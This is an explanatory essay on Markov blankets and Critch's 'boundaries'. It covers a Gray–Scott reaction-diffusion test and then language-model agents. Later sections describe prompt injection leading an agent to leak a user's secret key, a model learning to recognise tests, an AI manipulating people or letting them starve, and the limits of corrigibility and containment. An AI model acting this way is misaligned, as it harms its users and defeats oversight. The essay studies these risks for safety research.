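The Gray–Scott model describes two chemicals spread over a surface, a substrate with concentration u and an activator with concentration v (a lower-case v, unrelated to the internal state V). One unit of substrate and two of activator react to give three of activator. The concentrations change according to

∂u/∂t = D_u ∇²u − uv² + F(1 − u)

∂v/∂t = D_v ∇²v + uv² − (F + k)v

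The first term in each equation represents diffusion, and uv² is the rate of the reaction. Fresh substrate flows in at a rate set by F, and activator disappears at rate F + k.

Pearson had discovered the dividing spots three decades earlier, in *Complex Patterns in a Simple System* (1993). A spot is a patch of high activator concentration sustained by substrate that diffuses in from around it. Once the spot grows past a critical size, too little substrate reaches its centre, which decays and leaves two spots. Where spots are too crowded, they get too little substrate and collapse, and surviving spots at the edge of the hole refill it.

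The new test uses a 1,024 by 1,024 grid, with F = 0.018 and k = 0.055. At these values the spots keep dividing and disappearing chaotically. The result applies to only one of the twelve kinds of pattern that the 1993 paper illustrated.

Pearson took 500 snapshots of one long run, which gave about 96,000 observations, each of one spot at one moment. He also ran 1,000 shorter simulations from slightly disturbed copies of one starting field, which gave another 567,000 observations. Nothing in the model is random after the initial disturbance. The probabilities in the test are therefore frequencies across snapshots and runs, whereas Friston's theory assumes continuous noise and a steady state. The long run and the short ones give similar results, which Pearson considers only weak support for treating these frequencies as a steady state.

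### Core, ring and flux

The test still needs a rule for where each spot ends. Pearson's program marks every pixel whose activator concentration exceeds a threshold, which it recalculates for each snapshot. It separates touching spots with a watershed algorithm, which treats each spot as a bowl, fills all the bowls with water at the same rate, and draws a line wherever the water from two bowls meets. This sometimes cuts one spot in two, so the program then merges pieces that overlap too much. A typical spot has a radius of about 21 pixels.

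The internal state is the average activator concentration in the spot's core, and the external state is the average in a ring 24 pixels wide just outside the outline. Pearson chose the flux for the boundary, meaning the net amount of each chemical that diffuses across the outline. Substrate flows inwards and activator outwards in more than 99.9% of observations. This pattern is nearly guaranteed because the program defines a spot as a place with a lot of activator and little substrate, even though it looks like a sensory and an active channel.

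The core and the ring are very coarse summaries of a field with about two million concentrations. They can still prove dependence, because of the data processing inequality. For any functions f and g,

I(X;Y|Z) ≥ I(f(X);g(Y)|Z)

Averaging can reduce but not increase the information that two regions share, so if the core and the ring are dependent given the flux, the complete interior and exterior must be at least as dependent. This assumes that the outlines don't depend on the concentrations inside and outside them. They do to some extent, and Pearson calls the assumption reasonable but unverified.

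The inequality gives no such guarantee for Z. For example, the temperatures of two flats may be independent given the exact outdoor temperature but dependent given only whether it is freezing outside. A finer boundary variable can therefore pass the test when a coarse one fails, so the test can only reject the boundary variables that Pearson tried.

### Estimating the dependence from samples

The simplest estimate of dependence, Pearson, is the correlation between the residuals after linear regression of the core and the ring on the flux. But according to the survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a partial correlation of zero is equivalent to conditional independence only under restrictive assumptions, such as Gaussian variables. For example, a quantity that rises whenever the outside is unusually hot or unusually cold can have zero correlation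 with the outside temperature and still depend on it.

Conditional mutual information detects any form of dependence, but it is harder to estimate. Each of Pearson's estimates uses only 8,000 observations, so a grid of bins as fine as Aguilera and colleagues used for the Lorenz systems would be mostly empty. He therefore uses a nearest-neighbour method. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger developed it for two variables in *Estimating Mutual Information*, and later work extended it to include a conditioning variable.

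Each observation is a point with four coordinates: the core, the ring and the two fluxes. The program finds the distance from this point to its fifth-nearest neighbour, where distance means the largest difference in any coordinate. Within that distance, it counts the observations that are similar in flux (n_F), in flux and core (n_CF), and in flux and ring (n_RF). The estimate is

I(core;ring|flux) ≈ ψ(5) + the average of [ψ(n_F) − ψ(n_CF) − ψ(n_RF)]

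where ψ, the digamma function, is close to the natural logarithm but corrects for small counts.

Suppose that 200 observations have a flux similar to that of the chosen one, and that 40 of these also have a similar core and 25 a similar ring. If core and ring were independent given the flux, we would expect 200 × (40/200) × (25/200) = 5 observations to match in all three. The distance was chosen so that five do, so this point contributes roughly zero. If only 20 had a similar core, we would expect 2.5 complete matches. The actual five would be twice as many, so the point would contribute about ln 2 = 0.69 nats. A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.

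Pearson rescales each variable to a standard deviation of 1 because the fluxes are around 0.0001 and the concentrations around 0.1. Without rescaling, all observations would count as similar in flux, and the program would effectively not condition on it.

*Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (Mesner and Shalizi, 2019) shows that estimates of this type shrink towards zero as the number of conditioning variables grows. When Pearson added seven columns of random noise to the flux as a control, the estimate fell from 0.134 to 0.046 nats, although noise can't screen off any dependence. A low estimate with many conditioning variables is therefore weak evidence of independence.

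### Shuffling among similar spots

Even if core and ring were independent given the flux, an estimate from a finite sample would rarely be exactly zero. Judging whether an estimate is too large to be chance therefore requires its null distribution, the range of values that would occur under conditional independence.

Shuffling the core values among all the spots would break the link between core and ring, but also the link between core and flux, which conditional independence allows. Runge (2017), in *Conditional independence testing based on a nearest-neighbor estimator of conditional mutual information*, shows that a full shuffle makes the null values too low, so too many independent cases look dependent. He instead uses a local permutation, which gives each observation the core value of another with nearly the same flux. This preserves the relation between core and flux while removing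 any further relation between core and ring. In his experiments, choosing among the five to ten nearest neighbours worked well. With only one to three, the shuffled data stayed too similar to the original, and the test missed real dependence.

Pearson repeated a shuffle of this type 300 times on a sample from the short runs. The shuffled estimates averaged 0.0047 nats with a standard deviation of 0.0056, while the real data gave 0.137 nats, more than 23 standard deviations higher. He also tried the procedure on 48 artificial data sets constructed to be conditionally independent, and about 4% exceeded the threshold, where 5% were expected.

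Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that a conditional independence test that reliably limits false alarms for every continuous distribution can't detect any dependence. Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2021) show in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* that local permutation requires the distributions of the two variables to change smoothly with the conditioning variable, so that observations with nearly equal flux are nearly interchangeable. Shuffling over too wide a range of flux produces false alarms, while too narrow a range makes the test less able to detect dependence.

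The smoothness assumption seems reasonable for concentrations governed by diffusion. The estimate is also nearly thirty times the average of the shuffled ones, so a modest violation of the assumption wouldn't explain the difference. Spots in the same snapshot aren't independent observations, but the estimate stayed the same when Pearson used one spot per snapshot. With this much data, a test would detect even a trivial departure from independence, so he relies mainly on the size of the dependence.

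### Why conditioning on flux increases the dependence

In the linear test, flux seems to act as a partial blanket between core and ring. Their correlation in the long run is −0.255 before conditioning on flux and −0.198 afterwards. Conditioning removes 38–40% of the variance they share, measured by the squared correlation. The nonlinear estimates suggest the opposite.

| What the observer knows about the boundary | Dependence between core and ring (nats) | The same in bits |
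|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.076 | 0.11 |
| The flux of both chemicals | 0.130 | 0.19 |
| The concentrations of both chemicals at the boundary | 0.061 | 0.09 |

These values are from the long run. In the short runs, dependence rises from 0.075 to 0.137 nats when the observer learns the flux. Pearson also divided the observations into 20 groups by flux, and in 17 of them core and ring were more dependent than in all the observations together.

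He attributes the increase to flux being a collider, a common effect of both sides. By Fick's law, a chemical diffuses in proportion to how steeply its concentration changes, so the flux depends on the difference between the inside and outside concentrations. If you know that difference and one concentration, you can work out the other. For example, suppose the two concentrations are independent Gaussian variables, each with variance 1, and the flux is inside minus outside plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. Given the flux, the concentrations have a correlation of 0.5 and mutual information of 0.14 nats.

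In this example the new correlation is positive, but the correlation between core and ring is negative. Conditioning on flux may therefore bring the correlation closer to zero by adding an opposite dependence, so the linear figure of 38–40% may overstate how much flux screens the core from the ring. The linear test also misses most of the dependence. Two Gaussian variables with a correlation of −0.198 would share only 0.02 nats of mutual information, less than a sixth of the nearest-neighbour estimate.

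Flux was therefore a poor candidate for a blanket. Defenders of blankets could reasonably reply that the chemical concentrations at the boundary are a better candidate, since the inside and outside act on each other through these chemicals and the flux is computed from them. Pearson also tested the concentrations, which reduced the dependence by only about a fifth. He kept flux as his main boundary variable because switching to whichever variable works best could be criticized as fitting the blanket after the fact. The result for concentrations is more informative than the result for flux, but it isn't conclusive, because the test reduced an outline some 130 pixels long to two numbers. A more detailed description might screen off more of the dependence.

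The dependence doesn't seem to come from how Pearson drew the outlines. When he used a fixed threshold instead of the bowls, flux again raised it, from 0.086 to 0.148 nats, except in a group of crowded spots that he had to split apart. There, flux lowered a small dependence from 0.039 to 0.017 nats. Crowding, size and descent from a common ancestor don't explain the correlation either. It is three to four times as strong in older spots as in the youngest third, so it apparently builds up while a spot interacts with its surroundings.

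### A thick band, and disks with nothing in them

A wider strip of the field might screen the core if the outline is too thin to do so. Pearson's first attempt added the average substrate in seven shells around the spot, and the dependence fell to 0.001 nats. But the shells lay inside the ring that served as the external state and accounted for 86–92% of its variance. Conditioning on a noisy copy of the ring reduced the dependence nearly as much. A boundary that contains most of the external state always screens it from the core, so the low dependence is not evidence about the spot.

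He then used separate regions for the boundary and the external state. The boundary was a band of a given width around the spot, described by the flux and three averages of each chemical. The external state was a shell 24 pixels wide beyond the band. As a control, he repeated the measurement on placebo disks, which were the same size as the spots but placed where there was no spot.

| Width of the band (pixels) | Width in spot radii | Dependence for spots (nats) | Dependence for empty disks (nats) |
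|---|---|---|---|
| No band, only the flux | 0 | 0.173 | 0.217 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.092 | 0.018 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 0.032 | −0.008 |
| 24 | 1.1 | 0.000 | −0.006 |
| 40 | 1.9 | 0.004 | −0.006 |
| 64 | 3.0 | 0.001 | −0.002 |
| 96 | 4.6 | −0.002 | −0.002 |

True conditional mutual information is never negative, so the values below zero come from estimation error. Once the width reaches 24 pixels, slightly more than the radius of a spot, the dependence is at most 0.005 nats.

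The number of conditioning variables can't explain the whole decline for spots, because it is the same at every width from 8 pixels up, while the estimate falls from 0.092 to zero. Distance may explain some of it. A wider band pushes the outer shell further from the spot, and in the linear test most of the dependence given flux was within about one radius of the boundary. The band would then appear to screen off regions that depended little on the core to begin with.

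The empty disks also pass the test, with a band of only 16 pixels, and this result matters more for the criterion. Diffusion links each point only to its neighbours and smooths out differences, so a wide enough strip of the field screens whatever it surrounds. This screening is a property of the medium and doesn't reveal whether there is an organism, or anything else, in the middle. The two frames around a blank patch of Lenia had the same effect on infiltration. Separating a spot from its surroundings takes a thicker band than separating an empty patch, which is the opposite of what recognising an individual by its blanket would require. A band of 24 pixels also covers between three and four times the area of the spot inside it, which makes it hard to think of as a boundary.

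Pearson therefore claims only that the thin candidates he tried are not Markov blankets, not that the spots have none. His evidence comes from one model at one setting, and the paper is a single-author preprint. He reports using the AI model Claude extensively for the code, analyses and text, and says he verified all the results. The code is public, so others can check them.

He also calculated a variational free energy for the spots, using the ring as the hidden state and the flux as the observation. It rises before a spot divides and falls afterwards, as one might hope for in a living thing. But the distance between a spot's profile and the average profile, a far simpler quantity, follows almost the same curve, with a correlation of 0.93. The free energy can also be calculated whether or not the boundary screens internal states from external ones, so this pattern can't make up for the missing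 conditional independence.

The test applies to single moments, and Pearson accepts that a blanket may more naturally concern histories. In this model, however, the whole-history condition would be too easy to meet. The equations are deterministic and local, so for a fixed outline, the starting concentrations inside and the full history of the concentrations along the outline determine everything that happens inside. The outside can't add any information about the interior. The same is true of any closed curve on the surface, whether or not it has a spot inside.

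## Drawing the boundary around a language-model agent

A language model is a program that takes a text and produces a continuation. It becomes an agent when other software carries out the requests in its output, known as tool calls, and adds the results to its next input. A tool call might request a web search or a file edit. Such an agent should suit the criterion better than a chemical spot does, because its designers have already listed its inputs and outputs. Critch doesn't apply his definition to language models, so the treatment of each case here is inferred from his formulas.

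In the obvious division, V contains the weights (the numbers learned in training), the activations (the intermediate results of a computation) and the private memory (notes that only the model reads). P contains the prompts and tool results, and A contains the output text and tool calls. E includes the users, websites, other programs and the staff who run the system. One time step runs from an input to the completed reply.

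Many models keep nothing from one call to the next, so the surrounding software stores the conversation and sends all of it again each time. There is no infiltration if the engineer includes the whole conversation in P, but if she includes only the newest message and leaves the stored conversation in E, whatever earlier messages contribute to the reply counts as infiltration. Models also usually pick their words at random, according to probabilities they compute. If another machine supplies the random numbers, a choice between two equally likely replies adds 1 bit of infiltration, unless the engineer includes those numbers in P.

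Leaks in the other direction, called exfiltration, are sometimes desirable, because without them nobody could inspect the agent's internal states. When a safety team reads the model's private notes as it works, for example, information leaves V without passing through A.

### Memory files, weight updates and operators

Suppose an agent keeps notes in a file that it reads and edits through tool calls. If the file is part of E, the notes leave through A and return through P, so nothing leaks. If the file is part of V, nothing leaks as long as nobody else reads or edits it. Now suppose the file holds one random bit, and at each step a colleague has a 10% chance of overwriting it with a fresh coin toss. If the file is inside the boundary and the state of E already determines her next edit, the infiltration is 0.29 bits per step. If the file is outside, the infiltration is zero, because her edit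 reaches the agent only when the agent reads the file.

*How to determine the boundaries of the mind* treats perception and action as the boundary of the mind, and concludes that this boundary is nested and sometimes extends to include objects in the environment. A file that an agent uses as a private notebook could then be part of the agent. The leakage measures suggest that, in practice, the file belongs inside the boundary only if other people and programs can't read or write it directly.

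The same-time condition also rules out this kind of memory. An agent that writes a random bit to an outside file and remembers it soon fails the condition, even though the bit left through an ordinary tool call.

A weight update changes V, and whether it counts as infiltration depends on where it comes from. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose parameters are its internal state and whose learning rule computes the next parameters from the present ones and the current input. Such an update adds no infiltration, because V and P determine it. Developers of language models more often train on a separate system and then replace the weights. If that system belongs to E, the replacement bypasses P. Replacing 10 million 16-bit weights can add up to 160 million bits of infiltration in a single step, or 160 bits per step when averaged over a million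 steps.

These numbers don't measure how much the update changes the agent. Suppose an operator tosses a coin to choose between two weight files, and an observer knows the contents of both. The infiltration is 1 bit, even if one file makes the agent helpful and the other makes it malicious.

An operator can also change the agent's behaviour through its standing instructions, which are part of the prompt and cause no infiltration. Shutting the agent down does cause infiltration, amounting to 0.08 bits per step if there is a 1% chance of a shutdown at each step and E already contains the operator's decision. Blocking a tool call after the agent has emitted it happens entirely in E, but altering the call before the agent emits it sets the agent's action from outside and counts as a leak.

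### Copies that share their weights

Companies often run many copies of one model at the same time. Let two agents have the same weights, θ, and private memories m₁ and m₂. For the first agent, V consists of θ and m₁, while E contains the second agent's copy of θ and its memory m₂. Writing B for the first agent's boundary, the chain rule gives

I(θ,m₁; θ,m₂ | B) = H(θ|B) + I(m₁; m₂ | θ,B)

If the weights are fixed and known, the world distribution gives them probability 1, so H(θ|B) is zero. The copies may share billions of weights, but these contribute no mutual information because there is no uncertainty about their values. If the distribution instead gives eight versions of the model equal probability, and the boundary gives no information about which one is running, the shared weights contribute 3 bits. The remaining term measures any further dependence between the memories. It is zero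 if, for example, the two agents work on unrelated tasks.

Uncertainty about the weights breaks the same-time condition but doesn't cause infiltration. An observer who knows the first agent's V already knows θ, so observing the second copy can't improve her prediction. Clustering by mutual information merges identical agents, but known weights alone wouldn't cause it to merge these copies.

The calculation changes if both agents read their weights from a single file, because each variable can belong to only one part of the division. If the engineer assigns the file to the first agent, the second agent's replies depend directly on the first agent's V. If the file could hold either of two equally likely versions of the weights, and these answer a certain question differently, the second agent's first answer to that question adds 1 bit of exfiltration. Once E contains a record of the answer,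 repeating the question adds nothing. If the weights are already known, the exfiltration is zero.

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, discusses the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two copies of one agent each decide whether to cooperate. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Critch writes that because the twins take the same action, no Markov blanket makes one fully independent of an environment that contains the other. He concludes that the two should count as a single organism for this decision.

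His own leakage measures give a different result for deterministic twins. Infiltration and exfiltration are both zero, because each twin's internal state and input already determine her next action, so learning about the other twin adds nothing. The same-time condition can detect the dependence, but only if the choice is uncertain. If both options are equally likely and the boundary doesn't reveal the choice, the twins share 1 bit of information. They share none if the world distribution fixes the weights and the prompt, because that also fixes both answers.

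A person who knows the weights but hasn't run the model may still be unsure what it will answer, but she will expect both copies to give the same answer. Critch's world distribution doesn't represent this uncertainty, because the answer follows from facts that already have probability 1. It therefore seems reasonable for her decision theory to treat the copies as one agent, but infiltration and exfiltration don't justify doing so.

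### Boundaries by construction and boundaries in deployment

Programmers can guarantee a boundary inside a simulation, because they write every route between the agent and its world. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple agent that searches a virtual world for resources to meet three needs. If such an agent's code receives only a vector of observations and returns only a vector of actions, infiltration and exfiltration are zero under every world distribution, and nobody has to estimate them. The guarantee covers only the simulated variables, so the programmer can still pause the program and edit the agent's needs.

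Solms and colleagues say that their agent differs from a language model because the agent's mistakes threaten its survival, whereas a language model's false answers don't threaten the model's survival. A language-model agent could therefore have a perfect information boundary and still not count as a living system in Critch's sense.

Lewandowski and colleagues model an agent and its world as made of the same cells, which all follow one local rule. The world must be able to simulate any algorithm, as Conway's Game of Life can. In Life, a cell's state after one step depends on the cell and its 8 neighbours, and its state after two steps depends on the cell and the 24 around it. For any finite region, they define the boundary over k steps as the cells outside the agent's own description whose present state is needed to work out the region's state k steps later.

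The agent is a pattern with input, output and internal cells. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the boundary of the internal cells coincides with the input cells for some number of steps k, the agent acts as a policy with memory in a partially observable environment. The boundary then completely prevents infiltration into the internal state over those k steps.

But this protection depends on a very broad definition of input. The condition has to hold in every possible state of the world, so the input must include every outside cell that could affect the internal state, whether or not anybody meant it as a sensor. A stray pattern that crashes into the agent's side then counts as an observation. For a deployed language model, this would mean treating a faulty memory chip or an operator's edit as a prompt. Infiltration would then be zero even if someone had tampered with the model.

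De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, argues that several coupled agents, such as the robots in a football team, can form one higher-level agent if their coupling is suitable and a few summary variables can replace the detailed ones. His case is theoretical, and he doesn't compare the approach with existing methods on benchmarks. Language models need not minimise free energy as his agents do, but boundaries nest in the same way.

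When one language model assigns work to several others, its messages are sensory input for each worker but internal to the team. If two workers also exchange notes through a hidden file, the notes infiltrate each worker because they bypass its listed inputs, but they don't infiltrate the team because the file is inside its boundary. A company that checks only the messages between the team and the outside world would therefore miss the leak between the workers.

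Software allows a direct test that would be impossible on an animal. An engineer can save the agent's internal state, boundary and random numbers, change something in E, and rerun the next step. If the reply or the new memory differs, the effect of the change must have bypassed the boundary. If neither differs in 3,000 replays with randomly chosen changes, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 such changes would affect them.

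The test covers only the kinds of change she samples, so it would almost certainly miss a leak triggered by one secret password. It also requires access to V. A customer who can only send prompts and read replies can't hold the internal state fixed, so only the developer can run the test. A difference between replays can have an innocent cause. If a server's rounding errors depend on how many requests it is handling, another customer's activity could change a word in the reply, and this would count as infiltration too.

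### Containment, corrigibility and Critch's other problems

Critch wrote *«Boundaries», Part 3b* to show how the concept might help with eight problems in AI alignment. He says that each problem probably deserves its own post and that his main aim is to convey the idea. Most of the proposals are therefore short, and none includes an algorithm or an experiment.

For containment, Critch advises defining an AI's box by information flow instead of preferences, because observers can only infer preferences from behaviour. He is objecting to some people's suggestion that an aligned AI would stay in its box simply because we want it to. Defining the box by information flow lets an engineer look for exfiltration without first working out the model's preferences.

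Corrigibility is the problem of building an AI that cooperates when its creators try to correct it. Critch divides it into two requirements. The AI must open its boundary so that people can reach into its processing, for example to shut it down, stop an action or rewrite its code. It must also respect people's own boundaries by not interfering too much with their thinking about whether to do so, a requirement he credits to Garrabrant.

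This means a corrigible agent has to permit infiltration. We can't tell from the number of bits whether an operator or a thief replaced the weights, so a low leakage score isn't evidence of corrigibility, and a high one isn't evidence of an attack. Critch says a solution would specify how and when an AI should open its boundary, but he doesn't offer one.

Critch treats changes in human preferences as the counterpart of corrigibility, since letting somebody change your preferences also opens a boundary. People can use Bayes' theorem to update their beliefs, but they have no comparable rule for updating their preferences. Critch hopes to find one by studying embryos, whose cells build a body together while opening and closing gap junctions, the channels between neighbouring cells. He cites the biologist Michael Levin's work on these channels but doesn't derive a rule from it.

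The most mathematical proposal concerns mesa-optimisers, which are trained models that themselves pursue goals. Critch describes three nested loops: the model runs, training adjusts it, and people adjust what the training rewards. Each outer loop relies on an abstraction that ignores details of the loops inside it. If Abstr maps a full world state to a simplified one, and T and T′ are the transition rules for the full and simplified states, a good abstraction satisfies

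T′(Abstr(w)) ≈ Abstr(T(w))

In words, simplifying and then predicting gives about the same result as waiting to see what happens and then simplifying. Suppose a developer records only whether a model's code passes her tests, and uses this to predict whether the code will work for customers. If the model learns to write code that recognises the tests, what happens next depends on the details she ignored, and her prediction fails. Critch regards this as a kind of boundary violation. One could measure it in bits as I(Abstr(W′);W|Abstr(W)), which is how much information the ignored details add to a prediction of the next simplified state. This measure only detects the failure, and Critch doesn't explain how to train a model that avoids it.

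Critch also proposes "scoped consequentialism", in which an agent has both a goal and a scope that limits what it may consider and use. His example is an electrician, who may repair your thermostat but may not use it to send messages from your email account. The electrician would touch only electrical equipment in both cases, so a list of permitted objects isn't enough to define the scope. Similarly, a language-model agent's tools limit what it can do, but a tool that sends email for one purpose can send it for any other. Critch thinks combining the goal and the scope into one objective function would be a mistake, but he doesn't say how to represent the scope instead.

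He similarly uses boundaries to decide when an AI has done enough and when it has done too much. Enough is often whatever keeps a living or life-supporting system working, such as food for a person or money for a business. An AI has often done too much when it crosses another system's boundary, for example by moving a company's money without permission or destroying a park to build a road. These are sensible defaults, but somebody still has to decide which systems count, because a road network and a park can both support life and the leakage measures don't rank them.

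### Respecting the boundaries of people

David Dalrymple (davidad) and Chris Lakin want to use boundaries mainly to protect people from AI. Lakin defines a violation as infiltration across a person's Markov blanket. In *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, he suggests that an AI might locate these blankets by causal discovery (inferring causes from observations and experiments), but he doesn't offer a procedure. He remembers a member of the Causal Incentives Working Group answering roughly "yeah possibly" when he asked whether this could find agents in the real world.

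Dalrymple, also known as davidad, made boundaries part of a larger plan that goes back to his early draft, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. Lakin's 2023 *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* quotes the plan's "deontic sufficiency hypothesis". It holds that possible futures have features that people can understand and whose values technology can keep close to zero, and that keeping them there would make existential safety very likely. Dalrymple hopes that boundary violations can serve as most of these features.

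Under the proposal, people use language models to help them write their requirements in the formal language of a world model. A powerful AI stays in a box and produces plans for limited tasks over limited periods. People use a plan only if they can verify that it meets the safety requirements, including respect for human boundaries. The AI doesn't have to care about people for this to work, because the protection comes from checking its plans. But the check depends on the world model, so a harmful plan may pass if the model leaves out the way it could hurt somebody.

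Most of the requirements are prohibitions, and they deliberately omit many good things. The AI would have to prevent deaths from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, because cancer grows inside the person's Markov blanket and treating it could violate that boundary.

*What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (Lakin and davidad, 2024) discusses the plan's aims in more detail. Dalrymple wants to formalise rules against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation. To avoid excluding people, an AI could use boundaries to identify them in its world model and then treat them as players in a cooperative game, even if it could predict them well enough to treat them as part of the environment. He says he hasn't thought much about this. He also agrees that boundaries don't cover everything safety requires, and that people would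 have to specify things like clean air and water separately.

A simple ban on boundary crossings would stop a surgeon from removing a tumour even with the patient's consent. Dalrymple thinks that "boundary protocols", which he attributes to Critch, would be strictly better than his own version because they would let people consent to a crossing, but in 2024 he didn't see how to fill in the mathematics. He also called the single clock in the current definition inadequate and preferred a causal ordering, which can leave some events unordered relative to each other. He added that Garrabrant's approach draws on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. Such a method might also handle the uncertainty about what an identical copy will answer.

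Evan Miyazono, commenting on the dialogue, pointed out that some boundaries depend on a choice. Property rights and municipal borders vary with local law and custom. Even with the body, it is hard to say how much of a toxin one person may give another before it counts as a violation. Everyone breathes out carbon dioxide, so a rule that allowed no infiltration would forbid people to share a room. Setting a tolerance in bits doesn't solve this, because a lethal dose and a harmless one can carry equally little information.

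Lakin reported in 2024 that the blogger Scott Alexander had granted $40,000 for boundary projects and workshops, and that many category theorists were attending a five-day workshop on the mathematics. Dalrymple had by then started a much larger programme called Safeguarded AI at ARIA, a British government research agency. He added a note to his old draft saying that the programme's thesis had largely superseded it. The workshops and the programme show that researchers took the idea seriously, but they are not evidence that an AI can find and respect a person's boundary.

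### Influence through permitted channels

A commenter under *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* raised an objection that applies to every proposal based on leakage. The commenter argued that it doesn't help much to know that an attacker can hijack you only through your attack surface and not through an unnoticed side channel. The attack surface is the set of inputs a system accepts, which here is P.

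A language-model agent can have a perfect boundary by Critch's measures even when an attacker gains complete control of it. In an attack called prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in a web page, the agent fetches the page, and the model follows the instruction. Infiltration is zero because the instruction arrives as a tool result. If the agent then puts its user's 128-bit secret key into a web request, exfiltration is also zero because the key leaves through A.

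The same applies to people. If an AI persuades someone to hand over her savings, its words reach her only through her sensory state P, here her eyes and ears. Measuring how much information enters through P doesn't distinguish a lie from a true warning, because each can carry 1 bit.

The AI's knowledge of its victim doesn't count either. Lakin remarks in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* that the boundary abstraction fails if you have a detailed scan of somebody's brain and can simulate it. Making the scan would cause a lot of exfiltration. Afterwards the copy is part of E, and an AI could try thousands of messages on it and send the real person the one that works best, without any infiltration. The same-time condition would detect the dependence between the person's brain and the copy, but it would also detect the dependence between that brain and friends' memories of the person.

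Critch allows his two paramecia to exchange DNA as long as each one's decision rule keeps operating. By that standard, manipulation may be a violation because it stops the victim's decision rule from operating, even when no information bypasses the senses.

Suppose an agent faces conflicting instructions and follows its user 99% of the time. An injected text then changes its private memory, and from that point it follows its user only half the time. An observer who keeps using the old rule has an average error of

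0.5 log₂(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.01) = 2.3 bits

per decision. Infiltration is zero here, so all of this error is the rule's own misfit. Checking the decision rule can therefore detect a takeover that the leakage measures miss.

But the result depends on which rule the observer started with. Another permissible rule is "follow the user 99% of the time, but toss a coin if the memory contains the injected text". This rule has no error before or after the attack, so under it the attack isn't a violation. To call it one, somebody has to decide that following the user is part of the agent's real rule and that tossing a coin after an injection isn't. That is a judgement about how the agent should behave, whereas Critch wanted boundaries to be more fundamental than preferences.

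The observer could exclude the gullible rule by allowing only simple rules. But then a smoker who quits after a talk with her doctor would also stop fitting her old rule, and the doctor would have violated her boundary. We usually distinguish the doctor from a manipulator by whether the talk was honest and whether the smoker could judge it for herself. Critch seems to have a similar distinction in mind when he says that a corrigible AI must not tamper with a person's perceptions in a way that reduces the person's autonomy. His formula for infiltration can't express this requirement, because it takes the person's perceptions as given.

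Harm by omission is another problem. A commenter on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* imagines an AI that automates the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops maintaining it. People starve, although the AI has crossed nobody's boundary. These deaths violate Critch's requirement that the decision rule stay valid, because a dead person no longer follows one, but deaths that nobody caused violate it too.

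| Event | Does anything bypass the person's senses? | Does her decision rule keep operating? |
|---|---|---|
| A surgeon removes a tumour with her consent | Yes | Yes |
| An airborne virus kills her | Yes | No |
| A liar talks her out of her savings | No | Yes, if it includes how she responds to lies |
| A cancer that began in her own body kills her | No | No |
| An AI stops maintaining the food supply, and she starves | No | No |

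The last two events give the same answers, so no combination of the two tests can separate them. Yet Dalrymple's plan is supposed to leave out cancer, and it would be of little use if it allowed an AI to starve everyone. To separate the two cases, we have to ask what would have happened if the AI had acted differently, and what people were entitled to expect of it. The reply to the commenter takes this approach, arguing that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft. This is a reasonable moral view, but it relies on a theory of agreements that conditional independence doesn't provide.

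Engineers can limit what a permitted channel carries. Lakin's compilation includes the computer scientist Mark Miller's work on the object-capability model, in which a program can read or change a resource only if it holds specific permission to do so. An agent that may read email but has no permission to send anything can't pass on a secret key by email, even if it follows injected instructions. This protection works only for permissions that the agent can do without. An agent whose job is to write replies must be able to send text. If it can choose freely from 100,000 possible tokens (words or parts of words), a reply of 1,000 tokens can carry about 16,600 bits, enough for more than a hundred such keys. The commenter who raised the objection about permitted channels considered the extreme case of a mind that accepts no input until it is strong enough to handle it. That would stop every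 harmful message, but it would also prevent an assistant from reading its user's requests.
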